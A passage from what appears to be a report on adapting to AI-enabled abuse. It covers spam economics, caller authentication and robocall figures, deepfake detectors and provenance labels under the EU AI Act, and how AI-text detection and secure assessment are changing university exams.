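The researchers also added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists. About 0.007% of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, 0.002% at Yahoo and none at Hotmail, compared with 0.13% behind a commercial filter at the researchers' university. These figures cover only one campaign over a few weeks, but outsiders measured them. At most domains, the delivery rate from an infected computer was lower after the computer appeared on a blocklist, but many small domains seemed to have no effective defence.

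The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. At the time, renting a botnet cost a little under $80 per million messages, or more than $25,000 for a campaign of this size, so only the botnet's owners could have profited from it. The researchers saw about 1.5% of Storm's activity and estimated, with many caveats, that the whole pharmacy business took in about $3.5 million a year. They suspected that its profit margin was thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

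A small improvement in filtering can change what spammers do because their profit margins are thin. Suppose a spammer earns $100 a day, spends $80, and faces filters that stop 99.0% of messages. If the filters improve to 99.3%, 30% less mail gets through, income falls to $70, and the business loses $10 a day. The spammer then has to quit, find a cheaper way to send messages, or write more persuasive ones.

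Graham had predicted that good enough filters would make spammers stop. The long fall in spam's share of email suggests that he was partly right, though some spammers evidently still make money. Police and technology companies also shut down several large botnets around 2010, which may explain part of the fall.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost society roughly $100 for every dollar of revenue. They add that the cost would be much higher without private spending on anti-spam technology. Spam can remain expensive even when little of it is delivered, so an indicator that counts only the spam in people's inboxes misses the cost of blocking the rest.

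### Signed phone calls

Callers can fake their caller ID, just as email senders can fake their address. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, ordered phone companies to install a caller authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021 (Federal Register, 2020).

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how caller authentication works. The phone company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature with the caller's number and a grade. A grade of A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use that number. B means it knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number, and C means it can't vouch for either. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the grade when deciding whether to block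 the call or label it as suspicious.

Adoption of caller authentication has grown, if unevenly. TransNexus, a telecoms software firm, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its products. In its data, the share of calls that arrived with a signature rose from 38.0% in September 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025) to a record 54.8% in August 2026 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

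Robocalls nevertheless stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, which uses counts from the call-blocking company YouMail. The total then fell to 48.7 billion for the twelve months to June 2026, the lowest since November 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). But ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that July 2026 was the worst month in a year, with 4.35 billion robocalls.

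These totals include wanted calls, such as appointment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of the July figure. Complaints to the FCC are a more hopeful sign. The agency received 906,622 between 2020 and 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* calls a significant decrease. That could mean fewer bad calls, or that people have stopped answering unknown numbers and stopped complaining. Losses remain large, with scam calls and texts costing Americans $2 billion, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*. There might have been even more robocalls without STIR/SHAKEN, but nobody has a comparison country or period that would settle this.

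The grades show part of the problem. These are TransNexus' figures for August 2026:

| Grade | Share of all calls received | Share of calls with this grade that are robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The grade does carry information, since a C call is about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A call. But a phone company that blocked every C call would be wrong about 92% of the time, which is the base-rate problem again. And because A calls are so common, multiplying the two columns shows that roughly two in five of the signed robocalls had the top grade. (The share of all robocalls that carry a signature is a different quantity, and to find it one would also have to count the unsigned ones.)

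Some signers are unreliable. The ten providers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Providers that earn money from robocallers are grading their own customers. Even an accurate A shows only that the caller is allowed to use the number, and a scammer can rent a number legitimately.

Calls also lose their signatures when they cross older phone lines, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks. Among the largest carriers, 84% of traffic was signed in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025), a company that analyses calls for them, so the gaps are mostly outside this group. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some providers deliberately use old lines to hide which calls they signed.

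According to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*, the FCC's first report to Congress on the system found it effective at authenticating caller ID. That may well be true, but people who hate robocalls care about whether they get fewer of them. The FCC has since turned to the companies behind the calls. In May 2026 it proposed stricter conditions for each grade and tougher checks on the providers that pass calls along. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to American phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*.

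Email is easier to filter than phone calls because a mail provider can read a message before delivering it, and holding back a doubtful one does little harm. A phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before anyone has spoken. Email providers added authentication signatures to filters that already worked well, while phone companies had much less filtering to build on.

### Email written by AI

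Language models threaten the part of spam filtering that relies on a message's text. In 2002 Graham argued that spammers could beat a Bayesian filter only by making their messages indistinguishable from a person's ordinary mail, which he thought would severely constrain them because most spam is a sales pitch. A model can now write ordinary-looking mail on request, and the university filter that Czybik and colleagues tested missed almost all of it. This suggests that the constraint has largely gone, at least for that filter.

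Researchers at Columbia University and the security firm Barracuda studied malicious and unwanted emails that Barracuda's filters had caught. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing about half of the spam, but only about 14% of the emails that impersonate a manager or colleague to obtain a payment. These figures show that filters still stop a great deal of AI-written spam, but we can't tell from them how much the filters miss.

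The two findings are compatible. Bulk spam, whoever writes it, still comes from suspicious servers in huge numbers and links to sites that other users have reported. A single tailored email from a properly authenticated address has none of these signs, so filters may miss it even if they still block bulk spam. Google's 99.9% figure can't show whether this is happening, because it dates from October 2023 and covers all unwanted mail together. A better indicator would be the share of a fixed set of AI-written phishing emails that reaches test inboxes at the main providers, with the test repeated every year using a new set alongside the old one.

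Tailored email may also now be cheaper per click than bulk spam was. At 2008 rental prices, Storm's pharmacy spam would have cost about $2.60 per visit to the site. Czybik and colleagues' emails cost about 30 cents per click, at three cents an email and a click rate of 10%. The comparison is very rough, since the later figure leaves out the cost of sending and comes from emails that nearly all got past the filter. If tailored email is now cheaper, total spam volume could fall while email fraud gets worse.

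## Detectors and origin labels for synthetic images, audio and video

Spam filters use evidence from outside the message, such as which server sent it, but a video clip that people have copied from app to app carries almost no such evidence. People can check whether AI made the clip with a detector, which is software that looks for traces of AI in the picture or sound. They can also look for a provenance label, which is information attached to or hidden in the file that records where it came from and whether AI made it. Both methods usually work less well in practice than in the most quoted test results.

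### Training a detector

*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical detector. Its training data came from DeepSpeak, a collection of genuine and fake webcam videos. Software cut the face out of up to 50 frames per video, which gave about 380,000 training images, each labelled real or fake. A neural network predicted each image's label, and training adjusted the network's settings to reduce its errors. A second network processed the frames in order to detect unnatural movement, but most of the detector's performance came from single frames. The training and test videos showed different people, so the detector couldn't succeed by recognising faces.

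The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), also called AUROC. It is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. This detector's AUC was 99.7% on fakes made with the same tools as its training data. On fakes made with tools from about six months later, its AUC was 90.2%, and the share of fakes it caught fell from 98.7% to 64.2%.

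When the researchers trained the same design on the newer videos, its score went back up to 99.8%. The newer fakes still contained plenty of traces, but the old detector was relying on the wrong ones. However, the retrained detector wrongly flagged 24% of the genuine videos in the older collection.

A detector learns whatever separates the real examples from the synthetic ones in its training data, which is often a quirk of particular generators. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, give an example from their company, BitMind, which sells detectors. Its image detector was nearly perfect on 18 of 21 generators but scored only 85.6% on one called Hourglass. Many image generators make a small compressed version of a picture and then expand it with a decoder, which leaves a faint pattern. Hourglass produces the pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their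 detector partly relies on the decoder's pattern, although it easily caught images from some other generators without a decoder.

Ordinary handling of a file can lower a detector's score as much as a new generator can. In a benchmark that Miyachi and Uys cite, the older detector SBI fell from 85.7% to 36.1% when the testers shrank the images. A score below 50% means the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real pictures.

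### Scores on newer material

Until 2024, most tests used fakes that researchers had made themselves. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, instead collected items that users of social media and of a free checking service had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Detectors that had been close to perfect on academic benchmarks did little better than guess. The last row of the table comes from a later test, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues' *DF26* (2026):

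| Newer material | Detectors tested | AUC on academic benchmarks | AUC on the newer material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video circulating in 2024 | 3 open-source | 87–96% | 50–63% |
| Audio circulating in 2024 | 3 open-source | 99–100% | 43–58% |
| Images circulating in 2024 | 3 open-source | 94–99% | 52–56% |
| Video from seven generators of 2025–26 | 9 from research papers | 76–94% | 44–70% |

(Chandra and colleagues put the average fall for video at 50%, but the three video detectors they list fell by about 41%.)

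Commercial detectors did better. The best ones correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio clips and 82% of images. The researchers estimate that trained human analysts get at least 90% right. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team labeled some clips fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. But people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves, so the items in the collection are likely to be harder to classify than the average fake online.

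DF26 is a more controlled test. Shykula and colleagues generated 2,420 clips of people speaking in public and mixed them with 271 genuine ones. The nine detectors they tested didn't do well. These date from 2025 and 2026, but their developers had trained all of them on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, while the new generators create the whole scene. People didn't do well either, recognising barely half of the fakes.

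The researchers then retrained the best of the nine detectors on clips from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score on Google's Veo 3.1, which it had never seen, rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, but its score on Kling 3.0 fell from 71.0% to 69.9%. Retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average score across all generators from 76.0% to 72.3%. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure, but retraining on one new generator does not reliably improve detection of others.

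BitMind's detector is a useful guide to the commercial state of the art, because the company retrains it constantly and has published some unflattering figures. On the Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection, the April 2026 version had an AUC of 91.5% for images and 82.2% for video, slightly above the best commercial results of 2024. At its default setting, it caught 58% of the fake videos and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine ones. With the threshold set so that it flagged only 1% of genuine videos, it caught 24% of the fakes, which were already about two years old. Even at that strict setting, if one video in a hundred were fake, only about one in five flagged videos would be fake.

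Accuracy can be even more misleading than AUC. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake, so software that labels every image fake would be 79% accurate. Commercial services had the best typical performance, but some detectors that ranked the images well made poor decisions at their default threshold. Because only 21 images were genuine, each one wrongly labelled fake adds almost five percentage points to the false positive rate, so the test is too small to show how a detector performs at a 1% false positive rate.

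*Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which tested commercial detectors on political deepfakes, notes that each detector also has its own criteria for rejecting files. Chandra and colleagues left out any file on which a detector failed to run. A published score may therefore cover only the files that the detector could process.

### What a label proves

When a file has a provenance label, people don't have to guess where it came from. The main standard for signed metadata is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Fortune (2024) compared it to a nutrition label because it attaches details of where and how someone made or edited the file. In May 2024, TikTok became the first social media company to adopt it. A cryptographic signature ties the details to the file, so a valid signature shows who vouched for them and that nobody has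 changed the file since. It does not show that the scene is real, because a camera that signs its photos will also sign a photo of a fake image on a screen.

A generator can add a hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID, by making tiny changes to the picture or sound that people can't perceive but matching software can find. Finding the watermark is good evidence that a generator that uses it produced the item. Unlike metadata, the watermark can survive a screenshot. But Richings and colleagues warn that attackers could train software to remove watermarks or imitate them, and a convincing imitation could make a genuine photo look synthetic.

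A missing label is much weaker evidence of an item's origin than a label is. The item may be genuine, it may come from a generator that adds no label, or someone may have removed the label. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 images in a feed are synthetic and that viewers see a label on 30 of them. Of the 970 unlabelled images, 70 are synthetic, or about 7%, which is close to the 10% for the whole feed. If 95 of the 100 had labels, only 0.6% of the unlabelled images would be synthetic, and a missing label would be useful evidence that an image is genuine. It would still be weaker evidence against deliberate deception, since a forger can pick a tool that adds no label.

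### From the generator to the viewer

A label helps only if the generator adds it, every editing tool and platform on the way keeps it, the last platform displays it, and the viewer notices and understands it. If each of these five steps succeeded 90% of the time, about 59% of labels would work.

The first step already fails quite often. The online publication Indicator audited five platforms twice. Its second report, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry's standards body, IPTC, explains part of this. Meta AI marks AI content with a different metadata tag, and Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

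Platforms also discard labels. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. None kept the credentials or let users see them, and only YouTube showed any sign that the clip was synthetic, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In its second audit, in March 2026, it posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 out of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

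LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC. The technology works when the generator and the platform use the same system, so most of the remaining gap in labelling seems to come from a failure to coordinate.

These audits used tools from companies that have promised to mark their output, so they can't measure how much of the synthetic material in circulation carries a label. The research group AI Forensics instead examined search results on TikTok and Instagram. About half of the TikTok posts with synthetic images had an AI label. On Instagram, it found only 13 posts with synthetic images, and 23% of them were labelled. TikTok's figure may be higher here than in Indicator's test because creators can label their own posts, and Indicator tested only automatic labelling.

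There is much less evidence on whether viewers notice labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how many posts had an "AI info" label that users interacted with. This is a better indicator of whether viewers notice labels than the number of labels applied, but calculating the share noticed would also require the number of labelled posts where nobody interacted with the label.

### The European duty to mark and disclose

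Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now makes marking synthetic content compulsory. According to the European Commission, providers, who supply a generator, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Deployers, who use a generator, must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

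| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Publication of the voluntary code of practice |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its final guidelines on Article 50 |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication of the amending law that delays part of the marking duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 starts to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the delay for generators already on the market before 2 August |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the delay. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the delay covered only machine-readable marking by providers of older systems. Deployers have therefore had to disclose deepfakes since August. A provider that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's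 *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Companies can follow the code of practice to show that they comply, or prove in some other way that their measures are adequate. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The number of signatories is a poor indicator, because many are small firms and advertising agencies. Of the six companies that made the seven generators in DF26, only Google is on the list. The other five must still obey the law if they offer their generators in the EU, but regulators will have to assess their methods one by one.

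A more basic gap is that platforms that only host a synthetic video are normally neither its provider nor its deployer. Article 50 therefore mostly strengthens the first step of the chain, while the audits found many failures at later steps.

### Better things to measure

The most informative measure of a detector is the share of fakes it catches from generators released in the past month or so, with its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine items. This false positive rate has to be fixed because any detector can catch more fakes by flagging more of everything. BitMind's April detector flagged 80% of the synthetic videos that participants in its training contest produced around the end of June and the start of July, but the test included no genuine videos, so the result doesn't measure the detector's false positive rate. A good test also needs many genuine items, because with 1,000 of them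 a 1% rate is based on only ten mistakes.

A second indicator is the time to restored accuracy, which is how long after a new generator comes out the detectors people actually use take to catch as large a share of fakes as before, at the same false positive rate. This must include the time spent collecting examples, retraining the detectors, and getting the update to users. It measures resilience because it shows how fast defenders can repeat this work.

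No published figure properly measures how long a detector takes to recover after new generators appear, but BitMind's comparison of its own successive versions comes fairly close. The company tested three versions on one fixed set of videos from generators that the first had not been trained on, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The AUC was 86.4% for the November 2025 version, 90.4% for January's and 93.6% for April's. Miyachi and Uys write that new generators enter the training contest within hours, yet the product's AUC was still rising months later. The comparison doesn't report each generator separately or hold the false positive rate fixed, so it can't give an exact recovery time.

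Recovery time matters most when compared with how often new generators come out. Six of the seven generators in DF26 were released between November 2025 and March 2026, more than one a month. If detectors take two months to recover from each release, they are behind on at least two generators at any given time, even if they eventually detect each one well.

The figure to track for labels is the share of circulating synthetic items that viewers see with a label, preferably weighted by views. Researchers could estimate it by drawing a random sample of posts, identifying the synthetic ones, and checking whether an ordinary user sees a label on them. They would miss the fakes that nobody can recognise, which are probably the least likely to carry a label, so the estimate would tend to be too high.

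AI Forensics found that accounts specialising in automated AI content posted over 80% of the synthetic images in TikTok's search results. If those accounts all added labels, the labelled share would jump even if every deliberate deception stayed unlabelled, so deceptive items should be counted separately. Indicator's March audit is a useful baseline because it predates the EU's marking duty. Repeating it with the same tools and platforms would show whether the law has changed what viewers see.

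## How schools and universities changed assessment

AI-written coursework lets students get marks, and eventually degrees, for things they can't do. Teachers first responded by trying to detect it, much as platforms do with synthetic images. Some universities have since changed how they examine students instead, which makes education probably the best example so far of adaptation through institutional procedure.

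### Text matching and AI detectors

Before chatbots, schools and universities used detection software mainly to find copying. Text-matching software such as Turnitin breaks a student's paper into short runs of words, looks them up in a database of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, and reports what percentage of it appears elsewhere. Quotations and reference lists match too, so a teacher still has to read the highlighted passages. Turnitin has agreements with thousands of universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI*. Vanderbilt University alone ran 75,000 papers through it in 2022, according to DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin’s AI detection feature* (2023).

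Similarity scores are a poor indicator of how much students cheat. They can fall because students copy less, but also because students reword what they copy or pay someone else to write the paper (contract cheating). A newly written paper matches nothing in the database, whoever wrote it. Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia* reports that Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, hoped legislation and the courts would work against those who sell papers to students.

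A chatbot does the ghostwriter's job for almost nothing, and matching fails for the same reason. AI-text detectors therefore look for statistical habits. Some use the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability. After "the cat sat on the", for example, "mat" is likely and "neutrino" is not. The detector runs the student's text through a model and calculates its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are on average:

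**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word, and so on for all n words. If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, and at one in fifty it would be 50. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose likely words. The research group Epoch AI describes how three commercial detectors work. GPTZero uses perplexity and "burstiness", which is how much the improbability varies across a text. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers that their makers trained on examples, much like the deepfake detectors in the previous section.

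When a plagiarism checker finds matching text, the teacher can compare the source with the student's paper. An AI detector gives only a score, so an honest student who is flagged has nothing specific to rebut.

### Accuracy in 2023 and in 2026

In the best-known study of false accusations, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector, according to a summary in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

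The likely reason is that people with a limited vocabulary use common words, which lowers perplexity. Liang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now edited the essays. When they had it simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

That was a small set of essays, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out, and the detectors have since changed. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human passages, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on AI versions of them. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions on 495 passages by established writers and scientists, and on text from three recent AI models. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*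 (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from applicants to an American master's programme in public policy. Essays from the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT were almost certainly written by people, so any flag on them was almost certainly a mistake.

| Test | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0–2.4%, depending on detector and genre | 0–7% |
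| Epoch AI, plain prompt | 0%, 0% and 4% | 0–1% |
| Epoch AI, imitating an author's style | (same human passages) | 10–18% |
| Isley and colleagues | 0.3% and 0.8% of applicants | Unknown |

Isley and colleagues also found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. This is the best evidence so far against the 2023 finding, though applicants to a competitive master's programme presumably write better English than many first-year students. The other two tests included no student essays, and Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit the texts they were testing, which makes its results look better. An old open-source detector in their study wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, so a teacher who picks a poor detector can still get results as bad as those of 2023.

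Low false-flag rates also add up because students submit many papers. If a detector wrongly flags one paper in a thousand, an honest student who hands in 30 papers during a degree has about a 3% chance of at least one false flag. At a university with 20,000 such students, about 600 would be falsely flagged at least once.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) is more pessimistic about detectors. It cites independent studies that found substantial errors in both directions, and argues that a single score can't distinguish a student who had AI polish a draft from one who had AI write everything. The second point seems stronger now, because the best commercial detectors are good at recognising text that is entirely human or entirely AI, but a lot of student work is probably somewhere in between.

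### Sixty-three AI exam scripts

Markers are much worse at spotting AI-written answers without a detector. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted AI-written answers to take-home exams in a psychology degree at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The university set up 33 fake student accounts. The researchers gave each exam question to GPT-4 with a standard prompt and submitted 63 unedited scripts alongside 1,134 from real students. The markers did not know about the test, though virtually all of them knew that students might use AI.

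Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts for any kind of concern, leaving 94% unflagged. Only two of the flags mentioned AI. All four were on short-answer exams, which had no text-matching check. The system for the essay exams included one, but nobody flagged any of the 17 AI essays.

The AI scripts scored on average just over half a degree class higher than the students' scripts, or a little more than five percentage points. Only 16% of the students' scripts scored higher than the typical AI script in the same module. The exception was the one final-year module, where AI did worse than most students, but that result comes from three scripts.

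Scarfe and colleagues think their 6% detection rate probably overstates how well markers catch real cheats, who can edit what they submit. They also couldn't tell how many of the 1,134 real students had used AI. A current detector would probably have caught most of the 63 AI-written scripts, because they were unedited, and 2026 detectors rarely miss unedited AI text. But today's models would presumably write better answers than GPT-4 did.

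People can detect AI-written essays better than chance. When Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written, the officers' AUC was 70%, where 50% is guessing. Such judgments can shift average admission rates, but they are far too unreliable for accusing an individual. Applicants with AI essays were admitted less often than similar applicants without them.

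### What students admit and what universities record

*Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, from the higher education think tank HEPI, found that 94% of undergraduates in Britain use generative AI to help with assessed work. Freeman's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* put the figure at 53% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. The most common use is to have a concept explained, and some courses require AI, so these figures don't measure cheating. The share who put AI-generated text directly into their work is more informative, and it rose from 3% in 2024 to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*. A quarter said they generate text and edit it before submitting.

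AI detectors suggest that students may underreport their use of AI. Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay mostly written by AI, even though the programme made every applicant sign a statement ruling this out. American admissions essays and British coursework are too different to compare directly. In *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (2026), the blogger and philosopher Kumar cites a much lower estimate from the journal *Science*, a 9% rate of AI cheating, but points out that the data are from spring 2024.

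Two thirds of American teachers regularly used AI detectors, according to a 2024 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

Few figures exist on what happens after a detector flags a student. Washington State University (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, a third of its misconduct hearings on AI use ended in "not responsible" because the detector's score was the only evidence. The hearing boards could not tell whether those students had cheated. The university cancelled the detector. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) objects that the rules already forbade using a score as the sole evidence, and that some teachers used it only as a reason to look more closely, for instance by comparing a paper with the student's earlier writing.

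Other universities have also switched off Turnitin's AI detector, for different reasons. *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* (2025), an opinion piece in Daily Maverick, praises the University of Cape Town's 2025 decision and blames the software for a climate of fear among students. In Australia, the University of New England turned its detector off in February 2026 because it no longer needed one. Students there may use AI freely in "learning tasks", and "assurance tasks" take place under controlled conditions. The number of universities that have dropped detectors is therefore a bad indicator of adaptation, since some may have stopped looking for AI use without replacing detection with something better.

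### Securing part of the marks

The New England scheme resembles the University of Sydney's "two-lane approach". Students complete lane 1, or "secure", assessments in person under supervision, and the examiner decides whether they may use AI. They complete lane 2, or "open", assessments unsupervised and with any helpful tools. Teachers cannot restrict AI in lane 2, according to University of Sydney slides that list 13 types of secure assessment and 16 types of open assessment.

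The reasoning behind rules that stop teachers from banning AI is that nobody can enforce a ban on unsupervised work, so it mainly disadvantages the students who obey it. Curtin University's *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* likewise advises against bans where teachers can't detect a breach. TEQSA's *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible" and adds that allowing any AI in a task usually means allowing it for the whole task.

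TEQSA describes two ways to organise secure assessment, which a university can combine. It can put at least one secure task in every subject and require students to pass that task to pass the subject. This is quick to introduce, but it depends on dozens of teachers running secure tasks well. Or it can plan secure tasks across the degree, at the points where students need to prove a particular ability. This takes fewer secure tasks but much more coordination, and it suits professional degrees better than flexible ones.

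Australian universities have set different requirements for secure assessment. UNSW's *Assessment and Progression Policy Information Sheet* requires at least one secure assessment of each thing a degree promises its graduates can do. The University of Melbourne's *Assuring learning at Melbourne* requires secure tasks to carry at least 50% of the marks in each subject, with exceptions for degrees that plan secure assessment across the whole degree.

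If a rule only requires half the marks to come from secure assessment, students can pass while showing very little knowledge, unless they also have to pass the secure half. With a pass mark of 50, a student who gets 90 for AI-written coursework and 20 in a supervised exam averages 55 and passes.

Critics worry that universities will secure assessment in the easiest way, by going back to written exams. In November 2026, England's regulator, the Office for Students, called on universities to protect the integrity of assessment. *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) reports that the Guardian summarised this advice as a return to traditional exams and in-person presentations, and argues that universities can act on the regulator's call without scrapping coursework. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'*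 (2026), a university provost calls such exams a poor test of students' skills. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, had already warned that timed exams could narrow what universities assess and make existing inequities worse.

These objections are reasonable, since an exam hall is a bad place to test whether someone can carry out a research project. But a project that AI could have written doesn't test that either. One option is to keep the project and question the student about it in person. Business schools have been reviving such oral defences, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). Oral defences take a lot of staff time, though. One of the first-year modules at Reading had 295 students, and questioning each for twenty minutes would take about 98 hours.

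A secure assessment may also not stay secure. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports a case of cheating with smart glasses in New Zealand that an expert called the tip of the iceberg. Sometimes tests are barely supervised. A student told Kumar that during a test in a large lecture hall, he watched many classmates take out their phones and consult ChatGPT.

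### Measuring how far the change has gone

Written policies are the easiest indicator to count, but a high count may not mean that assessment has changed much. In 2024 TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, asked all 203 providers for a plan to deal with the risks of generative AI, according to iTnews' *Australian higher education providers to be asked for GenAI action plans*. All of them replied, according to the Digital Education Council, so an indicator based on written plans would have stood at 100% that summer. More than a year later, TEQSA wrote that many institutions were still struggling to put lasting reform into practice.

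In HEPI's 2026 survey, 65% of students said that assessment had changed significantly because of AI, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now “near universal” amongst students*. This suggests that assessment practice has changed, but a student might count anything from a new oral exam to a new paragraph of rules as a significant change.

The number of students caught is a worse indicator, because it depends on both how many cheat and how well markers detect it. Suppose 100 students in a department submit AI-written work and markers catch 6% of them, as at Reading, which makes six cases. If the number of students cheating doubles the next year and markers catch only 3%, there are again six cases, and cheating appears stable. If the number instead stays at 100 but markers catch 30%, there are thirty cases, and better detection looks like a rise in cheating.

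A university could use the Reading experiment's method to estimate how many AI-written scripts its students submit. If it planted a few AI scripts every year, it would know roughly what share its markers catch, and could divide the number of recorded cases by that share (six cases divided by 0.06 gives 100). The planted scripts would have to resemble what students submit, including the editing, or the estimate would be too low.

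The share of marks that comes from secure assessment is the most direct measure of how much procedures have changed. A university could calculate it from course records, weighting each subject by the number of students, and send someone to check that the "secure" tasks are supervised. It should also count the subjects that a student can pass without passing the secure part. Sydney already classifies its assessments by type, so it should be able to calculate the share. Melbourne's 50% is a target for the end of a three-year programme, and there seems to be no national figure for what universities have achieved so far.

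Even a high share of secure marks would not show that students are still learning. A university that supervised every assessment would stop awarding degrees for AI's work, but if its students had let AI do their exercises all year, many might fail, or teachers might quietly make the exams easier.

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, set a take-home midterm on which students averaged 96 out of 100, when the average was usually between 65 and 80. He suspected AI use and moved the final exam to a classroom. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine more didn't turn up, and the rest averaged 48, according to *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026), a summary of an Ars Technica report. Of the 27 who dropped out or stayed away, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm.

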